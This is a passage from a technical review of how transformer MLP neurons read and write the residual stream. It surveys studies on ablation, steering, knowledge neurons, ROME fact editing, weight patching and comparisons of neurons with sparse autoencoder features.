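Earlier measurements on models without gates gave a different result for where depletion occurs. In a master's thesis at MIT, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) compared every write vector in GPT-2 medium and the larger open model GPT-J with every read vector in the same model. The best matches were generally in the same layer, and many neurons' write vectors lined up with their own read vectors. Kearney had expected write vectors to match the read vectors of the next few layers, which would allow neurons to pass information forward.

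Kearney called neurons "preserve" neurons if their read and write vectors pointed the same way and "erase" neurons if they pointed in opposite directions. The proposed explanation is that the residual stream has limited room, so erase neurons clear out information the model no longer needs and preserve neurons protect important information from interference.

To test this, Kearney removed a few erase and preserve neurons from layer 1 of GPT-2, where they seemed most common. Removing an erase neuron substantially increased the correlation between the residual stream along the neuron's read vector and the MLP layer's output along it. Removing a preserve neuron made the correlation vanish or turn negative. A single neuron can therefore account for much of what a layer does along one direction. But the geometry almost guarantees whether the correlation rises or falls, because an erase neuron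 by definition contributes a negative correlation, and removing it must raise the total. The test doesn't show that the rest of the model benefits from the erasure.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured the cosines in GPT-2. The neurons that Gerstner and Schütze would call depletion neurons were mostly in the earlier layers, whereas in gated models they are mostly in the later ones. Gerstner and Schütze cite a similar finding for OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta, in which some early neurons detect a particular token and then suppress it. The OPT finding did not come from comparing weights, so those neurons may not have opposed read and write vectors. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have quite a different internal structure from models without gating.

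Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, confirmed the pattern for plain GELU models. They tested it against a better baseline than random vectors by shuffling which write vector belonged to which neuron within a layer. Their score for each layer rises when neurons write along or against their own read vectors, and when two neurons read each other's write vectors. In every model they trained, the real pairing scored higher than every shuffled pairing they sampled. In their largest models (405 million parameters), 83% of neurons wrote against their own read vectors, compared with half before training. In the smaller models where they traced the weights by depth, almost all neurons in the early layers did so, and neurons that amplify their input became common only in the second half of the layers.

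Training maintains these pairs. When Oh and colleagues shuffled the write vectors among neurons partway through training and then continued, each neuron's write vector moved back towards the one it had before the shuffle, while the read vectors barely changed. The opposition did not develop in models trained on text with its tokens in random order. What it does for the model is still unexplained. Through the middle of the network, about two thirds of the score came from neurons reading each other's write vectors rather than from each neuron's own pair.

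The gate may explain part of the disagreement between plain and gated models. Oh and colleagues measured how a small change in the stream affects a neuron's activation, averaged over many inputs. In plain models, this average almost always gives the same sign as the weights alone. In a gated neuron, the average includes w_in multiplied by Swish(g), where g is the gate term. Swish(g) can be negative on average if g is usually negative. Suppose g is −1 at nine positions out of ten and 1 at the tenth. The average of Swish(g) is then about −0.17, so a neuron with a positive cosine between w_in and w_out counteracts its input on average, even though it strengthens that input when g is positive.

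This makes a difference in OLMo-1B, a gated model that both studies examined. In its first layers, the weights indicate amplification, as Gerstner and Schütze found, but in the averaged measurement the most strongly coupled neurons oppose their input. In the last layer, the most strongly coupled neurons amplify their input, although the median cosine is negative. The two studies measured different quantities, one for all neurons and the other for the 16 most strongly coupled in each layer, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But "enrichment" in early gated layers describes the weights and may not describe the neurons' average effect.

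### From geometry to function

Similar directions don't always have the same meaning, as the Ireland and Dublin example shows, and double checking means that perpendicular vectors can have the same meaning. Gerstner and Schütze name both problems as limits of their method. They also acknowledge that they picked neurons they expected to be interpretable. The six neurons they studied in detail were all prediction or suppression neurons from the last four layers, and most were chosen because they had the most extreme token scores in their class. None came from the early-middle layers, where most input manipulators are, so they provide little evidence about whether a typical conditional enrichment neuron represents one concept.

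A successor paper, *Weakening neurons* (Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2026), sorts gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones. According to Oh and colleagues, it compares them with mismatched pairs, which replaces the fixed threshold with a baseline drawn from the model's own weights. The 2025 study contains no ablations, so its claim that early enrichment is a step in factual recall remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require removing the conditional enrichment neurons and checking whether the model still recalls the facts.

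## What happens when neurons are changed: interventions on activations and weights

A write vector may project clearly to "Dublin" and still not affect the answer, because later layers cancel it or other neurons write the same thing. To find out whether a neuron affects the output, a researcher has to change the neuron and see how the output changes. Most of these experiments have tested factual knowledge, where the output can be compared with a correct answer.

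### Ways to change a neuron

On an input x, neuron i adds a_i(x) w_out,i to the residual stream. Each intervention alters one part of that product.

| Intervention | What the neuron adds afterwards | What a change in the output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | nothing | the model was using the neuron's contribution |
| Mean ablation | average activation × w_out,i | the model was using the variation in the neuron's activation |
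| Activation patching | activation from another run × w_out,i | the difference between the two activations matters |
| Steering | chosen number × w_out,i | the write vector can produce the effect |
| Write-weight edit | a_i(x) × new write vector | the neuron is active at the right time and the new vector works |

Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary for a behavior, while steering tests whether its write vector is enough to produce an effect. Steering by fixing a neuron's activation at a chosen value makes it write the same vector on every input, so this tests only what the neuron writes, not what it detects. Editing a neuron's write weights changes what it writes on all later inputs but leaves detection intact. Setting the write vector to zero is the same as zero-ablating the neuron on every input. Some methods ablate only the part of a neuron's weights that belongs to one concept.

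### Compensation and unnatural values

Ablation can make an important neuron look unimportant. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, about 36 neurons carried the Michael Jordan reading, so removing one made little difference. Later layers can also compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer from a language model and found that another layer made up for it.

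Normalisation can also hide part of an effect. Suppose the final stream vector has length 10, with a component of 6 along the answer's direction, and one neuron wrote 3 of those 6. The normalised component is 6/10, or 0.6. Removing the neuron reduces the component to 3, but it also shortens the stream to about 8.5, so the normalised component is 0.35 instead of the 0.3 it would be at length 10. The neuron's measured effect is therefore about a sixth too small.

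The opposite error occurs when an intervention gives a neuron a value that it rarely has. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 that is active on 91% of tokens and has an average activation of 0.79. Setting it to zero puts the model in an unusual state, and any damage may come from that state rather than from the loss of information. Replacing the activation with its average (mean ablation) reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it. If a neuron's activation is 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth, its average is 1, a value it never takes.

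### Steering GPT-2 away from toxic text

In 2022, Geva and colleagues tested whether they could use their readings of write vectors to control a model. They searched the projected token lists of the 24-layer GPT-2 for words such as "safe" and "thank", and picked ten write vectors whose top tokens formed a coherent, harmless group. One promoted "peaceful", "stable" and "calm", and another promoted "thanks" and "congratulations". The search took less than five minutes, and they did not optimise the choice further. They fixed the ten activations at 3, a relatively high value, while the model continued 1,225 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text.

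The Perspective API, an automatic classifier, rated the 20-token continuations for toxicity. Geva and colleagues also tried ten random vectors from those whose top tokens the classifier rated as non-toxic. Their two other baselines, self-debiasing and a word filter, didn't involve neurons. Self-debiasing adds text that encourages a toxic continuation, checks which words become more likely, and lowers their probability in the real continuation. The word filter bans a list of words.

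| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten vectors chosen by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors chosen with the classifier | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | not given |

The ten hand-picked vectors cut toxicity by 47%, more than either outside baseline, but they raised perplexity by 17% and hurt fluency more than self-debiasing did. Ten vectors chosen with the classifier, with their activations also held at 3, reduced toxicity by only 10%. The larger reduction therefore depended on the content of the hand-picked vectors, not just on the disturbance from fixing ten activations.

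This is good evidence that some projected token lists predict what a write vector can do, but much weaker evidence about what the neurons normally do. With its activation fixed at 3, a neuron promotes "thanks" at every position, even where its read vector would have kept it inactive. The experiment amounts to adding a constant polite direction to the residual stream, and it would work just as well if the ten neurons had never helped prevent toxic text.

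### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used interventions to look for the neurons behind individual facts. They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and scored every MLP neuron by its contribution to the right answer. Let a be the neuron's actual activation and P(z) the probability of the right answer when that activation is fixed at z. The score adds up the slope of P as the activation rises from zero to a:

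score = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα = P(a) − P(0)

The second equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score is how much the model's probability would fall if this one neuron were set to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum, then discarded those that didn't recur across most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, to remove neurons that respond to grammar or wording.

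For 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.2 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none. Some of the shared neurons may be tied to the relation more than to the specific fact, like the "say a capital" neuron found in work on neuron circuits.

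| Intervention | Measure | Knowledge neurons | Comparison neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation set to zero | probability of the right answer | −29% | −1.5% |
| Activation doubled | probability of the right answer | +31% | −1.3% |
| Write vector edited | new answer ranked first | 34.4% of facts | 0% of facts |

The comparison neurons are those with the highest activations in the first two rows and random neurons in the third. The first row adds little evidence because the selection score already measured the effect of setting each neuron to zero. The effect is also modest. A 29% relative drop would take a probability of 50% to about 36%, which often leaves the same answer most likely.

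A test on sentences from the web depends less on how the neurons were selected. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the (masked) answer, compared with 0.019 when only the subject appeared. For the fact about Ireland's capital, activations were high on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and low on a sentence calling Dublin an iconic destination. So the neurons seem to track the relation between the two words as well as their presence.

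To edit facts, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's embedding from each neuron's write vector and added eight times the new answer's embedding. This succeeded for about a third of the facts. It shows that the neurons are active when they can influence the answer and that a large enough change to their write vectors can affect the output, but it doesn't show that the write vectors originally contained the old answer. Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by setting the write vectors of 20 neurons to zero. Doing this for places of birth roughly doubled perplexity on that relation and raised it by only 1.1% on other relations. For work locations, perplexity on other relations rose by 10.1%.

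### A whole layer's activations as the key

A rival account treats the layer as the unit of memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) begins with causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the subject's token vectors, which usually stops the model from answering correctly. The third repeats the second but restores one internal state from the first, to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

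Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

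In the per-neuron view, each read vector is a key and each write vector is its value. Meng and colleagues instead treat a layer's whole activation vector as one key, k, and the layer's output, W_out k, as its value. Both views describe the same sum but differ on where a fact is stored. In the per-layer view, a fact can depend on thousands of write vectors, none of which needs to mean anything by itself.

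Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), follows from this view. It averages the layer's activations at the end of the subject's name over several contexts to get a key k\*, and searches for an output v\* that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes the down-projection so that k\* produces v\*:

W_new = W_out + d (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here d = v\* − W_out k\* is the change needed in the output, and the matrix C records which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives W_out k\* + d, which is v\*.

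For example, suppose a layer has three neurons, C is the identity matrix, and the subject's activations are (2, 1, 0). The formula then adds 0.4d to the first neuron's write vector, 0.2d to the second and nothing to the third.

| Input | Activations | Change in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| The edited subject | (2, 1, 0) | 0.8d + 0.2d = d |
| A subject with some shared neurons | (0, 1, 2) | 0.2d |
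| A subject with no shared neurons | (0, 0, 2) | none |

The edit adds a multiple of the same vector to every active neuron's write vector, so it affects other subjects to the extent that their activation patterns overlap with the edited subject's. C⁻¹ reduces this side effect for patterns that are common in ordinary text. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, so the method may change thousands of write vectors to insert one fact.

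ROME made the model give the new answer for 99.8% of the statements in a standard test, but fine-tuning a single layer achieved 99.6%. Success on the edited statement alone is therefore little evidence of how the model stores facts. Meng and colleagues gave more weight to whether an edit carried over to paraphrases without affecting other subjects, and reported that ROME was better than earlier methods at doing both at once.

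### Editing a fact without finding it

If tracing finds the layer where a model stores a fact, editing the fact should work best in that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact, they compared the strength of the tracing effect in a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise.

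The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits in the layers that editing methods usually target worked even though many facts appeared to be stored outside those layers.

Part of the reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. This makes the problem for localisation worse, because an edit that succeeds in almost any layer can't show that the fact was there before. Hase and colleagues found a clearer link only when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, with a noisy subject and the true answer as the target. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did.

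Their result also weakens an argument used for single neurons. Dai and colleagues supported their choice of knowledge neurons by showing that editing them changes the answer. Hase and colleagues point out that this test doesn't show whether the same change would have worked elsewhere in the network.

### Facts, grammar and word frequency

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. They looked for neurons that help BERT choose "this" or "that" before singular nouns and "these" or "those" before plural ones. The search found two common neurons, one for singular and one for plural. The plural neuron appeared for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and never for the singular pairings. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammar was as localised as facts, and in the same top layers.

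The search for the plural neuron used only the four demonstratives, but setting the neuron to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely and most singular words more likely. These effects are expected of a "plural" neuron, but the probability of "scattered" also fell, even though that word can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together and doesn't encode the grammatical rule.

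The intervention also rarely changed the model's choice. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% in the most affected test and by less than three points in three others. An earlier evaluation cited by Niu and colleagues found that editing facts through knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. A few neurons can therefore shift probabilities consistently without changing the model's choice.

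ROME had the opposite weakness. It reliably changed how the model completed the edited sentence, but not how it completed other sentences that should have changed as a result. After an edit made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers store patterns of "token expression" that do not amount to knowledge.

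The toothache example is a serious problem for any claim that ROME edits a concept. The reversed capital is less clearly a problem, because ROME's key depends on the subject, so a memory keyed to "Canada" need not activate on "Rome". The failure shows the edit didn't give the model a consistent belief about Canada, but it is compatible with MLP layers being key-value memories.

### Concept vectors and failed explanations

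Some write vectors appear to hold much of a model's knowledge about a topic. In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong and colleagues (2024) searched Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B for write vectors whose projected tokens clearly described one concept, such as Harry Potter. Adding noise to such a vector made the model worse at answering questions about its concept, with much less effect on unrelated questions. Training methods meant to make a model forget the concept left these vectors almost unchanged and mostly suppressed their use.

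This is the closest match between a readable write vector and a causal effect on knowledge. But such vectors are rare, since Hong and colleagues searched specifically for clear cases and the benchmark covers a few hundred concepts, while each model has 352,256 MLP neurons. Damaging a model's general knowledge about Harry Potter also doesn't show that a single neuron holds a specific fact about him.

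In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B looks up the sport that an athlete plays, a real version of the Michael Jordan example. They narrowed the lookup to a few early MLP layers and found that a linear readout could recover the sport after those layers, but they couldn't explain how the neurons turned a name into a sport. Their tests counted against the simplest account, in which separate neurons each detect a full name and write the sport in one step. They recommended that researchers treat the lookup as a unit and study what the model does with the result.

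### The dispute over facts in 2026

The search for knowledge neurons has continued despite these objections. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extended it to a model that handles images and text. The paper reported that its method suppressed target facts better than an earlier one, though the earlier one disturbed other knowledge less. ROME and its successors also remain in use. Researchers still dispute whether successful interventions reveal stored facts.

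*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents the per-neuron and per-layer views as complementary and gives an example of how an inserted fact differs from a learned one. GPT-2 XL normally completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and nothing related to that answer appears among the top ten projected tokens until layer 39 of 48. After a ROME edit in layer 17, "Germany" is already the top token at layer 24. The edit seems to force an answer into the residual stream early, bypassing the process that produced the original one.

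Tracing was unstable in their examples as well. It placed the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. These are single cases, but they agree with the larger result of Hase and colleagues.

Balogh makes the strongest recent case against knowledge neurons, at least in the last MLP layer of the smallest GPT-2. The study applied Dai and colleagues' scoring method to 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of a prompt's 20 highest-scoring neurons came from the same group of 27, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Eight of those 27 neurons recurred in at least 16 of the 20 prompts, which is hard to reconcile with each fact having its own neurons. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8 percentage points, whereas Dai and colleagues had found a drop.

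Balogh concludes that these neurons control how strongly the layer intervenes and don't store facts. The contrast with Dai and colleagues is less direct than it looks, because Balogh describes no filter that keeps only neurons that recur across rewordings of one fact. Such a filter is meant to remove general-purpose neurons. A positive score in Dai and colleagues' formula also means that zeroing the neuron alone lowers the right answer's probability, so the rise must come from interactions among the 20 neurons or from a difference in how the scores were ranked or computed. Meng and colleagues locate recall in the middle layers, so the absence of facts from the last layer wouldn't refute them. Balogh accepts that middle layers may promote correct answers and leaves open what happens in BERT.

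Small groups of neurons influence a model's factual answers, and weight edits can override those answers, but neither result shows where the model stores a fact. On this evidence, the claim that a handful of neurons stores each fact has not held up in general.

### Legible and entangled neurons in one layer

The 27 neurons come from Balogh's attempt to describe the whole layer using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Seven of them are active on roughly 80–90% of tokens, and each responds to a different regularity, such as lists or continuing clauses. On average, the layer lowers the probability of the actual next token by 0.020 when all seven are active and raises it by 0.187 when none are, so it helps most on text that is hard to predict.

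The other 20 form three groups, which Balogh identified from how often they fire when one neuron, number 2123, is strongly active.

| Group | Share of the layer's output size | Change in perplexity when set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5 neurons that promote common words such as "the" | 54% | +0.2% |
| 10 neurons that mainly suppress wrong candidates | 23% | +1.3% |
| 5 neurons that detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |

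The output shares apply to the 11% of tokens on which neuron 2123 is strongly active. The group that writes the most has little effect on prediction, so the size of a neuron's contribution is a poor guide to its importance. Ablating the three groups one at a time raises perplexity by a total of 1.2%, but ablating all 20 neurons at once raises it by 2.1%. Redundancy or compensation between the groups would produce this difference.

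Neuron 2123 shows that a neuron can be easy to interpret but have little causal effect. It reliably indicates which pattern of activity the layer is in, but setting it to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. Balogh compares it to a vote counter whose removal doesn't change the election result.

The remaining neurons, about 3,040 of 3,072, were hard to interpret individually. When Balogh added up their contributions on 160 factual prompts, the right answer ranked in the top ten for only 18. Most of these were highly constrained phrases such as "300,000 km per second". For the prompt about France's capital, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. These results suggest that a layer can contain a few readable neurons without being readable as a whole, but the study covers only one layer of one small model, and sparse autoencoders might reveal more structure in these neurons.

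### Arithmetic in symbols, text and code

Arithmetic offers a better test than facts, because researchers can generate thousands of problems with known answers. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier described a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether Llama 3 models use the same neurons when a problem appears as symbols, Python code or a word problem.

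They scored neurons in each format by replacing activations with those from a different problem and measuring the effect on the answer. In Llama-3-8B, they studied the final token position in layer 16 and above. The lists for the three formats overlapped most when limited to the 50–100 highest-scoring neurons per layer. Longer lists overlapped less, as expected if the formats share a core set of neurons and the lower-ranked neurons are specific to one format.

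Naganna and colleagues tested this core with two opposite interventions. In one, they kept the shared neurons and replaced every other MLP neuron in the late layers with its average activation. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100–500 neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the correct-answer signal. In the other, they replaced only the shared neurons, and performance fell rapidly, while replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect. They computed the averages separately for each position, counted back from the end of the prompt, which makes the replacement values less unnatural than zeros. Attention and the earlier layers stayed intact throughout, so the result doesn't show that these neurons can do arithmetic alone.

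Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one.

| Operation | Failures corrected |
|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | over 97% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% |
| Division, from word problems to symbols | about 90% |
| Any operation, random neurons | close to 0% |

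They conclude that failures mostly come from wrong activations in a shared circuit rather than from a different circuit. The high recovery rates support the claim that the neurons carry the answer in a common form, but they don't show where the original error occurred. Both runs have the same correct answer, and a linear probe can already read it in most successful runs by layer 19, so the copied activations may just carry an answer that was already computed. The error could have occurred earlier, for example when attention gathered the numbers.

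The study also only partly supports the claim that each neuron represents one concept. Nearly all of the shared neurons for addition, subtraction and multiplication matched at least one arithmetic pattern in every format, so they do have recognisable roles. But many matched several patterns, and on average only 31% matched exactly the same set of pattern families in all three formats, so giving a neuron a single label would often be wrong.

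### Swapping a neuron's weights between two models

Activation patching can show that a neuron carries a signal without showing that the neuron creates it. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The researchers copied one neuron's weights, including its gate, linear read and write vectors, from the trained model into the base model and changed nothing else. If that neuron's training matters, the base model should become more like the trained one on the same input.

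The test covered six instructions, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas, in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. For each instruction, Sun and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that appears when the trained model receives that instruction. They scored each neuron by how much swapping it closed the gap between the base and trained models along that direction. If the similarity to the direction were 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the trained model and 0.25 after the swap, the score would be 0.05/0.4, or 12.5%.

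In the main example, which concerns capital letters, activation patching identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in the early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Removing the early neurons caused more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons help create the signal and that the heads gather it and pass it on.

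No single early neuron accounted for the behavior. Removing the first few had little effect on performance, but removing more caused an abrupt collapse. Testing early neurons one at a time could therefore miss a group that the model needs. Neurons in later layers had more additive effects and clearer vocabulary projections.

Testing every neuron exactly was also slow, taking about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the largest. A gradient-based approximation took less than 30 seconds, but only 80% of its top 1,000 neurons matched the exact list in the smallest model, and 49% in the largest. Sun and colleagues therefore used it to screen neurons and confirmed the candidates with exact swaps.

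Ranking neurons by their gate vectors or their linear read vectors recovered much of the ranking based on those two and the write vectors combined, while write vectors alone did much worse. Restoring neurons also worked best when they were selected using the gate and linear read vectors together. For these instructions, training seems to have changed when neurons activate more than what they write. A researcher who compared only the token lists projected from write vectors before and after training could therefore miss much of the change.

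## Neurons compared with learned features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated patterns, so many researchers stopped treating them as a model's basic units and trained separate networks to find better ones. These networks also have write vectors, which can be compared with those of neurons to see which more often stand for single concepts. Recent comparisons suggest that the learned networks have a smaller advantage than researchers had assumed, although the tests used have weaknesses.

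### Learned write vectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a vector y from inside the model, such as an MLP layer's output, in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc y + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training pushes ŷ towards y while keeping most entries of f at zero. Researchers hope that a network with many features, only a few active at once, will give each concept its own feature even where the layer's neurons mix concepts. A transcoder has the same form, but it computes f from the MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, notes that transcoders, unlike SAEs, let researchers trace features through an MLP layer to other features.

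The columns of W_dec are write vectors in the same sense as a neuron's, but they are not part of the original model. Training shaped a neuron's vectors to help predict text, and a feature's vectors to imitate the layer while keeping few units active.

Learned features reproduce an MLP's output only approximately. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, an SAE explained 70% of the variance in the MLP's output and a transcoder explained 64%. Summing the contributions of all 9,216 neurons gives the output exactly, but keeping only the ten largest activations at each position explained 16% of the variance. This comparison is uneven because the SAE and the transcoder had roughly 100 features active at a time.

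### A benchmark score and its floor

These figures come from *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), which ran neurons from five models through *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests designed for SAEs. In its interpretability test, a language model describes a unit from texts that activate it. A judge then uses the description to pick out which of 14 new texts activate the unit.

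| Units in the middle layer | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | not tested |
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Neurons, ten largest activations only | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons of a randomly initialised model | 0.679 | 0.656 |

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that the score is the share of the 14 texts that the judge classifies correctly, and that "none" is an allowed answer. Two of the texts come from the unit's strongest activations, two from a sample weighted by activation, and ten from the remaining texts at random. If the unit is inactive on all ten random texts, a judge who always answers "none" scores 10/14, or 0.71, without reading the description. Ye and colleagues describe the test as having only two activating texts, which would raise that judge's score to 0.86, more than any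 unit in the table. Always answering "none" probably scores lower for ordinary neurons, because they are active on so much text that some of the random examples will activate them too.

The differences are therefore small in absolute terms but large compared with the usable range. In Gemma, the judge classified an average of 10.9 texts correctly for SAE features, 9.9 for neurons and 9.5 for the random model. The neurons were closer to the random model than to the SAE in Gemma, but somewhat closer to the SAE in Llama.

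Keeping only the ten largest activations nearly closed the gap in both models. Part of this gain may come from the test, because a unit that is rarely active is also rarely active on the random texts, which makes those texts easier to classify. The table has no matching baseline for the filtered neurons, because the random model's neurons were not filtered.

Other SAEBench results also need a baseline. One test measures whether a simple concept, such as words beginning with S, is scattered over several units. Neurons scored 0.000, better than the SAE's 0.087, but the random model also beat the SAE, with 0.007. Another test measures whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. With every method, the other attributes stayed the same at least 94% of the time, but the intended attribute changed at most about 1%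 of the time. An edit that did nothing would leave the other attributes the same every time. SAEs did clearly better than neurons at removing a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession, scoring 0.170 against 0.041 in Gemma, though Ye and colleagues warn that this score is unstable.

### Why a random model can look interpretable

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A judge received a description of a feature and excerpts with tokens highlighted, and had to decide whether the highlights were correct. For the smaller models, scores were lower for the random copies than for the trained models, but for the largest model they were similar.

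A random model still assigns the same starting vector to "coffee" every time the word appears, and its layers preserve enough of that vector for a feature to respond to it. The description "activates on the word coffee" is then accurate, even though the model has learned nothing about coffee. In a control that gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence, the scores fell to near chance.

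Heap and colleagues found that features in the trained and random models differed in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high score therefore shows that a unit's activity is easy to describe, but it doesn't show that the model learned a concept or that the trained model's features are meaningless.

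Some tests of this kind can be passed without reading the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 stored runs of the highlighting test and found that incorrect examples averaged 3.6 highlighted tokens and correct ones 1.9. A rule that only counted highlights reached a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 84% for the language models used as judges. This makes small differences between methods harder to trust, although it doesn't prove that the judges used the shortcut.

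### A blind rating by one person

Ye and colleagues also had one of the paper's authors rate 50 randomly chosen units of each type from Gemma-2-2B. The annotator saw the ten texts that activated each unit most, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced the unit.

| Source of the 50 units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
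| Neurons, ten largest activations only | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

By this measure, neurons were nearly as interpretable as SAE features, though most units in both groups were uninterpretable. The annotator found a pattern in 28% of the neurons and 30% of the SAE features. With 50 units in each group, the margin of error on this difference is about 18 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage for either group. The transcoder's 26-point lead over neurons is harder to attribute to chance. Most of that lead came from surface patterns, such as a particular word or a mix of digits and letters.

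The margin of error doesn't cover the uncertainty from relying on a single annotator, since another person might judge differently what counts as a pattern. The blinding was also weaker for ordinary neurons. In a second task, the annotator tried to guess where each unit came from, and identified 86% of the neurons by their small and variable activations. For the other three types, the annotator was right 13% to 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The annotator rated no units from a random model, so the results don't show how often they would have found a pattern there.

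All of these results concern what activates a unit, not what its write vector means.

### Do the two methods find the same vectors?

If a transcoder recovers the units that a model already has, many of its write vectors should match those of neurons. Ye and colleagues found few matches when they paired each neuron in Gemma-2-2B's middle layer with the transcoder feature that had the most similar write vector. The cosine similarity was above 0.9 for 5.7% of neurons and no higher than 0.3 for 41%. In a manual check, just over 60% of the pairs above 0.9 seemed to agree in meaning, so units with very similar write vectors can still respond to different texts.

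Neurons that had a similar transcoder feature were easier to interpret. Of 50 such neurons, 23 had a recognisable pattern, compared with 9 of 50 neurons that had no similar feature. The transcoder may have split the other neurons into simpler parts, or it may have produced features that the model doesn't use. Ye and colleagues could not tell which.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found far more overlap in later layers. To compare read vectors as well, they needed a single read vector for each gated neuron. Let g be the gate term and u the linear term. When g is large and positive, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to

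g × u = ¼ [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

If the two read vectors are perpendicular and about equally long, the activation is most positive for inputs along w_gate + w_in and most negative for inputs along w_gate − w_in. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore counted each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation. The shortcut requires g and u to be similar in size, because the scale of w_in is otherwise arbitrary.

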